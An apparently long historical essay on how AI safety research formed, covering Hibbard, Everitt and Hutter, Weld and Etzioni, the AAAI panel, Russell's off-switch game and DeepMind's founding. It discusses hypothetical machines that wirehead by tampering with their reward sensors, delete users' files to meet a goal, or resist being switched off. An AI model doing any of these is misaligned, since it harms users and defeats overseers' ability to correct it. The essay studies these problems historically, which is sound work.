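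Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, began with the example of his own dogs. He could not see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by that belief. He proposed that a machine should similarly infer a model of the world from its past actions and observations, then score the state of the world according to that model.

Suppose a machine's goal is to keep a dog fed. Its model gives a 90 percent chance that the dog will be fed if the machine fills the bowl, and a 10 percent chance if the machine plays its own camera a recording of a dog eating. If a fed dog scores 1 and a hungry dog 0, filling the bowl is worth 0.9 and playing the recording is worth 0.1, so the machine fills the bowl. A machine that scored the picture from its camera would play the recording.

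Hibbard demonstrated the method on two simple examples but did not prove that it works in general. Because the machine has to learn its model, its designers must describe what they care about before they know how the model will represent it. If they describe a dog, for example, and nothing in the finished model matches the description, the machine has no usable goal.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, credited Hibbard with the idea and tried to make it easier to apply. They noted that someone has to write his scoring rule by hand, which is hard for an aim like making people happy and harder still if the model is a neural network that nobody can read. Their machine instead learns the rule by treating rewards as evidence of what people want. Because it could tamper with that evidence, they had it predict both how likely it is to receive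 a given reward in each situation and how likely the situation is to deserve that reward. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree.

A chess machine that jams its sensor on "win" is almost certain to receive the reward for winning. But if it doesn't yet know which positions are wins, it might see only a one-in-three chance that the position deserves that reward, since the result could be a win, a draw or a loss. The two predictions disagree, so the machine isn't allowed to jam the sensor. Everitt and Hutter proved that a machine under this restriction has no incentive to wirehead. It remained an open question how to give the machine starting beliefs that make the predictions agree whenever the sensor works properly.

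### What Hibbard's case can settle

Hibbard produced a result, and other researchers built on it. Muehlhauser and Helm also cited his work on utility functions when they described the kind of machine they meant. But no research program formed around him. One of his 2012 papers won a Singularity Institute prize for AI safety. Hibbard (2019) wrote in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that the paper "has since been largely forgotten".

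Hibbard's early proposal was mistaken, and he had meant the column mainly as a political argument, so it is not a fair test of whether good ideas need an organization. But Yudkowsky also gave up his early designs. While he looked for something better, he had colleagues, donors and a growing readership, and others carried on the work when he turned to other things. Hibbard also found something better, but he left no successors to continue it.

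By the time other researchers used Hibbard's work, he was also less of an outsider. Conferences on general machine intelligence had begun in 2008, and a journal soon followed, so mathematical papers like his had somewhere to appear. In April 2012 he told Muehlhauser that he still considered the political problem harder than the technical one. Muehlhauser replied that his own biggest difficulty was a shortage of good researchers, and he treated Hibbard as one of the few. The Institute made Hibbard a research associate that December. Technical content could survive without an organization of its own, but it depended on journals, conferences and a readership that other people had built.

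### How new fields form

Sociologists would have expected Hibbard's ideas to have trouble spreading. Scott Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that the ones that succeed have champions who build networks and alliances. The four propositions Frickel set out with Neil Gross fit the Institute unevenly. Frickel and Gross would expect a movement with good places to meet recruits to do well, and the Institute had LessWrong and its visiting fellows. They would also expect it to struggle until it put its case in terms that AI researchers cared about, which it was slow to do. Their proposition about high-status founders fits worst, because by that measure Joy and Rees should have done better.

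The sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins asked in 1966 why experimental psychology took off in Germany when scholars elsewhere had similar ideas. They attributed this to the academic job market. Openings in physiology had become scarce, so physiologists such as Wilhelm Wundt moved into philosophy, which had lower prestige but more vacant chairs, and took their laboratory methods with them. Historians have disputed parts of this account. If it applied to AI, we would expect lasting work where people could get paid to bring the methods of one discipline to the questions of another. Machine ethics fits fairly well, because it joined programming to moral philosophy inside universities. Joy and Rees had no reason to make such a move, since they already held better positions than a new subject could offer. Yudkowsky doesn't fit at all, because he had no discipline to move from and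 lived on donations.

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examined fields that donors had tried to build. Muehlhauser had left the Institute for Open Philanthropy by then, and he picked cases partly for their resemblance to AI safety, so the study isn't an independent check. It is still useful because it includes fields that stayed small.

Muehlhauser's most detailed case is bioethics. American doctors had neglected medical ethics, and the theologians and philosophers who took it up full time became the experts whom courts and government commissions consulted. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Muehlhauser thought donors had probably played a major part in this, for $10 million to $20 million. If AI is similar, the first people to work full time on a neglected subject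 become its experts, even without the usual credentials. This explanation fits the Institute better than the other two do. But the Tuskegee syphilis scandal and the first heart transplants also made bioethics urgent, and nothing comparable happened in AI in the 2000s.

Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and Drexler's version of nanotechnology both had donors and loyal supporters for decades but hardly grew. Their supporters courted the public before doing much science and dismissed researchers in neighboring fields, who then shut them out. The Institute also put popular writing ahead of technical work for years, so one would expect it to have stayed small, as it did in its first decade. Muehlhauser was very unsure whether the supporters' behavior had held cryonics and nanotechnology back, since what the two fields proposed may be infeasible. If infeasibility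 was the real obstacle, the Institute owed much of its later success to progress in AI that it had done little to bring about.

Another of his cases suggests why starting early still helped. Free-market economists around Friedrich Hayek began organizing in 1938, when their views were unpopular. They had a worked-out alternative ready when inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and discredited the prevailing theory. The Institute likewise had arguments and recruits ready when deep learning made its subject urgent. But Hayek's ideas also appealed to rich businesses, which paid to spread them, while the Institute had to find donors who shared its fear.

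### The groups nobody remembers

All these comparisons start from cases that left a record. Suppose 20 small futurist groups each had a dedicated founder, a few donors, a mailing list and a 5 percent chance of lasting for decades. The chance that at least one would last is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Anyone who studied only a survivor would credit its founder, donors and mailing list, although the groups that failed had them too.

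The Extropy Institute was one such failure. It had conferences, a lively mailing list and a head start of several years, but it closed in 2006. The Singularity Institute nearly ran out of money in 2004 and later survived a large theft, so luck must be part of the explanation for why it lasted. A fair test would need a list of the groups founded around 2000, including those that soon disappeared, and nobody appears to have compiled one.

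The work of individuals is even easier to lose. Hibbard's is easy to trace partly because his web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists his rejected papers and the letters that the *New York Times* did not print, along with everything he published. Someone else may have had a better idea in 2001 and been forgotten because they kept no such list.

The small number of cases also makes it hard to separate the explanations. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, and five cases can show at most five of them. The Institute had full-time staff, donors and a forum at the same time, so comparing cases can't show which of these it could have done without. Linköping University's *The origins of new disciplines in biology* describes a study of 22 research areas over nearly two centuries, but even 22 cases would be few for separating six explanations. The project starts from the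 premise that good ideas always outnumber the resources to pursue them, which is consistent with what happened to Hibbard.

The order of events within a single case is more informative. Yudkowsky was arguing on the SL4 list in February 2000, before the Institute existed. Full-time work and small donations began when it was founded that July, large donations began in 2006, and precisely stated problems appeared only from about 2012. Neither the large donations nor the precise problems can explain how the Institute survived until 2006. The most likely explanation is that Yudkowsky worked on the question full time, and a few dozen readers cared enough to argue with him and sometimes to donate.

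## Academic AI and Stuart Russell as a separate route

In its early years the Singularity Institute was short of money, researchers and places to publish. University AI departments had all three, and in 1994 two of their members stated a precise safety problem. Universities are therefore the obvious place to look for a way the field could have formed without the Institute.

### A call to arms in 1994

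Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington worked on "softbots", programs that take an order and plan for themselves how to carry it out. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the hypothetical example of a softbot that is told to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. Asimov's fictional First Law puts avoiding harm to people above obeying them, and Weld and Etzioni wanted planning programs to follow a similar rule.

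Their main proposal was a constraint called "dont-disturb". The user states a condition, for example that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The program may not make that condition false for any file for which it was true at the start. If an action would do so, the program has four options:

1. Check whether the damage already existed at the start, in which case the action changes nothing.
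2. If the action does damage only in certain circumstances, make sure those circumstances don't arise.
3. Keep the condition true in some other way.
4. Drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the program considers deleting a research paper. The paper exists and deletion always removes it, so the first two options fail. The third works if the program copies the paper to tape first. Without a tape drive, the program has to find something else to delete, and if it finds nothing, it refuses the order.

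The program only has to avoid making matters worse. If the user wants all files kept private and one is already public, the program needn't hide it. A program that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint of this kind, so users can add as many as they like without creating a contradiction. Weld and Etzioni also proposed a weaker constraint, "restore", for changes the program can undo at the end, such as decompressing files to search them.

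The method assumed that the program had all the relevant information, that nothing else changed while it worked, and that its actions always had the expected effects. It also protected only what somebody had thought to list. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the program a numerical measure of harm instead, an approach that Stuart Russell of Berkeley and others were trying to make practical. They decided against it because the program might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one.

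Weld and Etzioni called their paper "a call to arms", but few researchers responded. A 2009 book on safety in systems of many agents reprinted it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took up much the same problem in 2016, using the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases. When Etzioni later returned to Asimov, he proposed three rules for regulators, which appear in Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated*. Under these rules, which don't deal with how a machine plans, AI systems should obey the laws that apply to their operators, disclose that they are not human, and keep confidential information private.

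The 1994 paper appeared at a leading conference and posed a problem that a graduate student could have started on immediately, but this was not enough to produce a lasting research program. The most likely explanation is that the softbots of the time could do little damage and both authors had other research to pursue.

### A panel of skeptics, 2008 to 2009

The next opportunity came in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Etzioni and Manuela Veloso, the roboticist who had debated Joy in 2001, among the members. It does not list Russell.

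The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference center where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs chose the site partly for its symbolism, but they saw a large difference between the two meetings. The biologists had recently learned to alter genes and had paused some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers openly described their progress as somewhat disappointing.

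*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But its members also agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on verifying what complex systems might do. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to work out how likely each version of it was. The skeptics thus wanted some of the same research as the Institute, but they did not fund it or name anyone to do it.

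Some members thought the panel was meeting amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, so outside warnings probably helped to put the subject on its agenda. But they also made the subject easier to dismiss. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist.

The panel's most lasting result was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study directly to the panel, which had raised more questions than one meeting could settle. Horvitz approached Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted in June. A standing committee appoints a group of experts every five years to assess AI and its effects on society. Loss of control was one of 18 topics Horvitz suggested. He wanted researchers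 to address the fear even if it was unwarranted, by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by working out how to prevent them.

Horvitz also expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to matter more than the concerns some people had raised. The study's first report, in 2016, found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The study gave universities a permanent place to discuss loss of control, but it was set up to review other people's research, and in 2014 there was very little research on this subject.

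### "What if we do succeed?"

Russell had been asking about the consequences of success for much longer. He was born in England and became a professor at Berkeley in the 1980s. In *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, Russell (2019) traced the question to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*. A young literary theorist in the novel asks a panel of famous critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and they have no answer. Russell thought the leaders of AI would be just as unprepared to say what would happen if they succeeded.

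Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" It appeared in 1995, five years before the Institute existed. They mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. The book became the standard introduction to AI, used at more than 1,300 universities, so a large share of the profession encountered the question. It didn't lead to a research program, even at Berkeley. A student web page at Stanford University from about 2004 listed Russell among the experts who expected useful household robots, in contrast to the gloomier de Garis.

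By its third edition, in 2010, the textbook discussed the possibility that AI could end the human race. It cited Good on the ultraintelligent machine, Omohundro on how a chess program might endanger society, and Yudkowsky on how to design a Friendly AI. Norvig and Omohundro had both spoken at the Institute's Singularity Summit in 2007. Either Russell or Norvig may have written these pages, but Russell was a co-author of a book that described the Institute's central problem three years before he spoke about it in public.

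Russell recalled that in 2010 the people who doubted that superhuman AI would be a good thing were mostly outsiders. By 2013 he had become convinced that the issue belonged in mainstream AI and was possibly the most important one facing humanity. He did not tie the change to any single event, but the timing suggests that technical progress had a lot to do with it, since deep learning had begun to produce dramatic results around 2011. Selman attributed the wider change of mood among AI researchers to machines finally learning to see and hear, after decades in which planning and reasoning programs had relied on somebody else to supply sensory information. The outsiders' arguments were already in Russell's textbook, and progress made it harder to postpone dealing with them.

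### Speaking out, 2013 and 2014

Russell first put the question to his colleagues in August 2013, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. He organized and chaired a panel there with money from the field's oldest journal. His slides, *The Future of AI*, began with the reasons people work on AI and then quoted Good's line about the last invention. He added that success would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The panelists included a former president of AAAI, the developer of Google's driverless car, and Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

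Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher on the panel, described the session soon afterward in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013). She had expected a small audience because it was Friday afternoon and no more papers were to follow, but the hall was completely full. When someone asked what the speakers were recommending, Russell urged AI researchers to organize as scientists had done over biological weapons under President Nixon, and to do better than the physicists had with the atomic bomb. Joy had used the same precedent in 2000, but now a prominent AI researcher was presenting it to others in the field.

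In November Russell tried out his ideas on a general audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He asked people to imagine that a superior alien civilization had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said that this would cause pandemonium, but that the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had caused very little reaction.

Russell reached a much larger audience by writing about a film. In April 2014, after National Public Radio asked him about *Transcendence*, he went to see it and watched activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. He then wrote about the film for the *Huffington Post* with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all, and complained that almost nobody studied the problem outside a few small nonprofits. They named four, including the Institute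 and Bostrom's group. Russell therefore took a public position some months before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, but he already knew of the people who had worked on the subject before him.

### Puerto Rico, the grants and the Berkeley center

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark and Tallinn had helped found the year before, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico. The participants included Russell, Bostrom, Musk, the founders of DeepMind and staff from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute.

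The meeting produced an open letter, which Russell drafted and was the first to sign, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). Thousands of others signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction, so people who disagreed about superintelligence could all sign it. It cited the AAAI panel as a forerunner. An accompanying list of research priorities, by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute, also covered the Institute's work on machines that accept being switched off.

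Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research within days of the conference. In July the institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and awarded them about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge center on AI policy. Russell and MIRI also received grants. Weld received one for work on ethics in planning programs, 21 years after his call to arms. Other recipients included Wendell Wallach, from machine ethics, and Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, who had both served on the AAAI panel.

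The number of applications suggests that many academics were willing to work on some version of the problem once someone would pay for it. Some had probably relabeled existing work. But Weld had understood the issue since 1994, and he finally got funding for it because of people who feared superintelligence.

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy provided about $5.5 million, roughly eleven times what it gave MIRI that year. Selman and Michael Wellman, another member of the AAAI panel, joined as investigators. The center's doctoral students could work on AI safety while earning an ordinary computer science degree, which MIRI had never been able to offer.

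### Learning what someone wants by watching

The center's main technical idea came from research on insects. In 1997 Russell was talking with two biologists, Michael Dickinson, who studied fruit flies, and Bob Full, who studied cockroaches running on a treadmill. They hoped to train a simulated insect by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward for good movement, but nobody knew what a cockroach is trying to achieve when it runs. On a walk to the supermarket, Russell noticed that he was adjusting his steps to the slope and the broken pavement. He realized that they should instead work out the reward from the behavior, which they already had.

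He called this inverse reinforcement learning and described it publicly in 1998. He and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggested using it to teach a machine a skill by letting it watch an expert, and to discover what a natural system is optimizing. Neither use concerned the danger from AI. Russell later learned that economists had studied a similar problem since the 1970s.

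The method starts with a rough guess about what someone wants and improves it by observing what they do. Suppose a machine has no information about whether Harriet, a traveler, prefers aisle or window seats. If the airline assigns her a window seat and she accepts it without looking at the seat map, the machine can infer that she probably doesn't care much about sitting on the aisle.

This method alone doesn't produce a helpful machine. A robot that learned Harriet's desire for coffee as its own goal would want to drink coffee. It would also assume that she behaves as she would if nobody were watching, although a person teaching a robot shows and explains things. Russell's group dealt with both problems in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author, wrote as a doctoral student. The paper describes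 a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives the full definition. The reward is r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is the human's objective. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. The human benefits when the robot learns faster, so she has a reason to act informatively.

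An example from Russell's book shows the difference this makes. Harriet wants paperclips and staples, and her values for one paperclip and one staple add up to $1. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Robbie, the robot, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. He initially considers every value of a paperclip between $0 and $1 equally likely.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 48 cents to her and a staple 52 cents. By herself, she would make two staples, worth $1.04, since one of each is worth only $1. But if she does that, Robbie concludes that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $47.84. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 more of each, for a total of $51. She gives up 4 cents to show him that she doesn't much mind which he makes.

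If a paperclip is worth *v* dollars and a staple is worth 1 − *v*, Harriet's choice of two staples leads to 92 staples worth 92(1 − *v*) dollars, while choosing one of each leads to a total worth $51. Two staples are therefore better only if *v* is below about 44.6 cents, and by symmetry, two paperclips are better only if *v* is above about 55.4 cents. Robbie never learns the exact value, but he learns enough to make the best choice available to him. A robot that assumed Harriet was acting alone would misread her, because someone working alone would make one of each only if the two were worth exactly the same.

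Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the game reduces to a standard problem in which one decision maker must act without seeing everything that matters. Such problems are hard to solve at realistic sizes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a faster method, tested on a cooking task with three ingredients and a varying number of recipes. It concludes that aligning a machine in the real world is still far off.

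### Why an uncertain machine accepts an off switch

The same approach gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and the same colleagues presented this result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), and Russell's book works through a version with numbers. Robbie can book Harriet a hotel but doesn't know how much she will like it or its price. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. He has three choices:

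- He can book the hotel immediately. Its expected value is +10, the middle of the range.
- He can switch himself off, which is worth 0.
- He can tell Harriet his plan and wait. There is a 40 percent chance that the hotel is bad for her, in which case she switches him off and the value is 0. There is a 60 percent chance that it is good for her, in which case she lets him go ahead and the average value is +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

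Robbie waits because 18 is more than 10. The extra 8 is the harm Harriet prevents, a 40 percent chance of a loss that averages 20. He doesn't need a reward for being switched off. He infers from her pressing the switch that the plan was bad, and he wants to avoid bad plans.

The Institute's researchers had tried to choose the right score for being switched off. In their analysis, the person's decision to press the button gave the machine no information about whether its goal was correct. The final version of the Berkeley paper discusses their work and calls the two models similar in spirit. Russell's group had approached the same problem differently, using a method they already had.

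The result depends on how uncertain the machine is. If Robbie believes the hotel is worth between +5 and +15, he still expects +10, but he also expects Harriet to approve every time. Waiting is then worth the same +10, so if interrupting her has any downside, he books without asking. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want can't do anything useful for them.

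The person also has to be fairly reliable. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, whatever the hotel is like. When she is right, waiting is worth 18 on average. When she is wrong, she blocks the good hotels and approves the bad ones, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*, which falls below 10 once *e* exceeds about 31 percent. Russell considered this reasonable, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. But a very capable machine might come to treat all people as unreliable.

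A more serious problem arises if the machine's starting beliefs rule out the truth. If Robbie is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, but it is actually worth 12 cents, he will gradually become certain that it is worth 25 cents. He then has the wrong goal and no reason to ask Harriet about it. Russell's remedy was to give every logically possible preference some probability, but he conceded that this is difficult because people can have preferences that nobody thought to describe. Uncertainty makes a machine easier to correct while it is still learning, but designers still have to make sure it learns the right thing.

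Russell had a personal explanation for this approach. *AI and Uncertainty* describes him riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. In Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world*, he recalled that the music made him think about what matters in the quality of human experience. Nobody could write that down as a goal, so a machine would have to serve it without a full description. The story helps explain why he chose this solution, but he had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013.

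### Which steps needed the Institute or Bostrom

Two parts of Russell's route clearly did not depend on Omohundro or the Institute. By 1995 he was asking what would happen if AI succeeded, and he developed inverse reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to safety. He could also have found the off-switch problem elsewhere, since I. J. Good, whom he quoted in Beijing, had explained in 1970 why a switch would not be enough. Russell's group did cite Omohundro and the Institute, whose work probably saved them time.

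Russell's change of mind in 2013 is harder to judge. He had known of the question for 18 years without acting on it, which suggests he needed something more. That may have been the Institute's concerns, which his textbook described by 2010, or the marked improvement in machines by 2013. Machines would have improved anyway, and Russell had Good and Wiener to read, so he would probably have reached the same view without the Institute, perhaps a few years later.

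The conference and the grants depended much more on the network. Yudkowsky had convinced Tallinn that AI was a worry, and the Singularity Summit had helped interest Tegmark. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book five months before he gave his $10 million, and Burden suggests the publicity around the book contributed to growth in research and funding. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Karnofsky had first examined the subject because GiveWell's readers kept asking him about the Institute. Without these people, Russell could still have applied to ordinary public funders, and his reputation would have attracted students.

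Academic AI alone would therefore most likely have produced one good research program, at Berkeley, on machines that learn what people want. Other universities would have had less reason to join. In 2009 the members of the AAAI panel had much the same knowledge as Russell and recommended some of the right research, but several of them took part in it only after the Future of Life Institute offered grants. This route also relied heavily on Russell. If he had kept to his other work in 2013, no AI professor of his standing would have been making the same case to the profession at that time.

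## DeepMind as a separate route

Russell approached AI safety as a professor, with a textbook to his name and the support of a department. DeepMind may be another route, through industry. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010, Legg had already written in his doctoral thesis that superintelligent machines might cause disaster. Within a year or so the company had money for researchers, and it had its own machine-learning systems to experiment on. But this route may not have been entirely separate, because the founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the Singularity Institute's conference.

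### Shane Legg before 2010

Legg trained in mathematics in New Zealand and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to *Machine super intelligence*, the notice for a talk he gave (Wood, 2009). One of the companies was Webmind, which Ben Goertzel ran in New York. Legg heard Yudkowsky speak in New York around 2000. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which had alarmed Joy, by Legg's own account persuaded him at about that time that human-level AI was likely within a few decades.

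It is therefore impossible to say clearly what Legg believed before he met anyone from the Institute. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, counts a DeepMind co-founder among the people Yudkowsky inspired. Legg remembered the talk only vaguely, but he recalled that Yudkowsky seemed to think the singularity could come within ten years.

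In 2003 Legg returned to university to study under Marcus Hutter in Switzerland. Hutter had described an ideal machine, AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, considers every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses the actions that should bring the most reward. Legg turned this theory into a measure of intelligence:

1. Place a machine in every computable environment and record its average reward in each, on a scale from 0 to 1.
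2. Give each environment a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in binary digits of its shortest description.
3. Add up the weighted rewards.

An environment that takes 10 binary digits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the total exactly. The definition fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since a machine can score very highly whatever the rewards are for.

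In the last pages of his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and argued that nobody could rule out a machine capable of causing one in the foreseeable future. He said that societies had needed centuries to settle moral questions as plain as racial equality, so they could not expect quick answers about intelligent machines. He concluded that waiting until the machines were clearly on their way would leave too little time to find those answers.

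Legg called the Institute perhaps the "premier organisation" working on the problem, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. He also named Joy, Bostrom and Rees as notable people who had discussed the dangers. Legg, who would later hire safety researchers, thus knew of the outside warnings. He cited them to show that others took the subject seriously, but did not credit them with prompting his own concern.

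### Legg's quarrel with Friendly AI

Legg agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger but disagreed about what to do. In comments on Yudkowsky's posts, apparently from around 2008, Legg argued that the Institute was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, and would probably not finish first. He wanted people to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a term he had suggested to Goertzel. He also thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI was a kind of general AI problem, with the unstable solutions ruled out. Legg answered that this did not improve the Institute's chances of finishing first.

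In 2009 Legg proposed that the Institute act like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that stalled and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design safe. DeepMind would have been a natural candidate for this kind of funding.

On October 31 of that year, Legg described what he called the Halloween Scenario to an audience of 50 in London (Wood 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). He expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations a second and researchers would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like machines, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. There would still be no practical theory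 of Friendly AI. He was right about the supercomputers and the missing theory, but the systems that startled people in the early 2020s had learned to predict text and owed little to new discoveries about the brain.

Legg told an interviewer in 2011, a year after founding DeepMind, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of engineered pathogens. He gave a "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance that it would cause human extinction soon after reaching human level, and thought nobody had a good estimate. He expected serious study of the danger to remain on the fringe until AI improved.

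### What Hassabis wanted

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and designed computer games before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He wanted to build intelligent machines long before the Institute existed. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, an interview with his biographer Sebastian Mallaby, begins his story in 1994, when Hassabis was a teenager at Cambridge and had concluded from his reading that formal logic would not be enough to produce intelligence.

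There is much less evidence that Hassabis worried about the danger so early. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, he was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that AI would be safest if one team built it. He imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded site, an idea that Mallaby traces to the Manhattan Project and to the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*. He could easily have come up with this plan without the Institute. But there is no comparable record of him writing about loss of control before he met Legg at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London in about 2009.

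Suleyman, the third founder, had worked on social policy and conflict resolution. He later pressed hardest of the three for outside oversight. Nothing suggests that his concern came from the Institute.

### The Summit and the first investors

In August 2010 Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to another *Book Review* of the biography, on Substack, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey also credits Yudkowsky with connecting DeepMind to Thiel and with influencing Thiel's early investments in AI more generally. The Institute may therefore have helped DeepMind both by making the introduction and by giving Thiel a reason to be interested.

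Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested in DeepMind. Shortform (2026), summarizing an interview with Mallaby, says Thiel's partner Luke Nosek championed the deal when most investors saw AI as a dead end. Hassabis had no product to show. Neuron Makers, an online history, calls the company close to unfundable by ordinary standards, but also names Horizons Ventures, the firm of the Hong Kong investor Li Ka-shing, among its early backers. By late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream.

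Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, which gave him some influence with people who were trying to build a general intelligence. At about the same time, he was evaluating the Institute's work, and he discussed it with Karnofsky in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published.

| Contact | Probable result without it |
|---|---|
| Legg's work for Goertzel, around 2000 | No change to his worry about AI, though he might have stayed a software engineer |
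| Yudkowsky's New York talk, around 2000 | The same company, perhaps with a founder less concerned about safety |
| The Canadian Singularity Institute's $10,000 prize for Legg's thesis, 2008 | No change |
| The Summit and Thiel's investment, 2010 | A later start with other investors, and some chance of no company |
| Tallinn's investment | Other investors |

The prize came after Legg had finished his thesis, and the Swiss National Science Foundation had paid for the research. The New York talk might also have happened without the Institute, since Yudkowsky was writing and speaking before it existed.

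Only the meeting with Thiel is hard to replace. Hassabis had already run a games company and knew how to raise money, and Thiel's complaint in 2012 implies that other investors had become more interested in AI by then. Without the meeting, it therefore seems more likely that DeepMind would have been delayed by one to three years than that it would never have been founded. But if it had opened in 2013, it would have had to compete for researchers with Google and Facebook, which were by then hiring deep learning experts. Its founders might have ended up working for one of them, with much less power to set terms.

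### The ethics board

DeepMind used that power in January 2014, when Google bought it. Newspapers reported prices between $400 million and $650 million. Facebook had offered more. According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis turned Facebook down after concluding that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, considered AI no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He also rejected a bid from Elon Musk, mainly because Google could promise enough computing power.

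TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) reports that safety was a formal condition of the sale. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but the board achieved little, and Google never published a list of its members. At one meeting in 2015, held at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, a rival. Hassabis believed they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Musk said he did not want a single corporation to control AI. The meeting was meant to keep AI development in one careful group, but it helped to split it between two competitors.

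### Teaching a machine to ignore interruptions

DeepMind's technical safety work began with the more modest problem of switching a machine off. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford published "Safely Interruptible Agents", on how to stop a machine that learns from rewards without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

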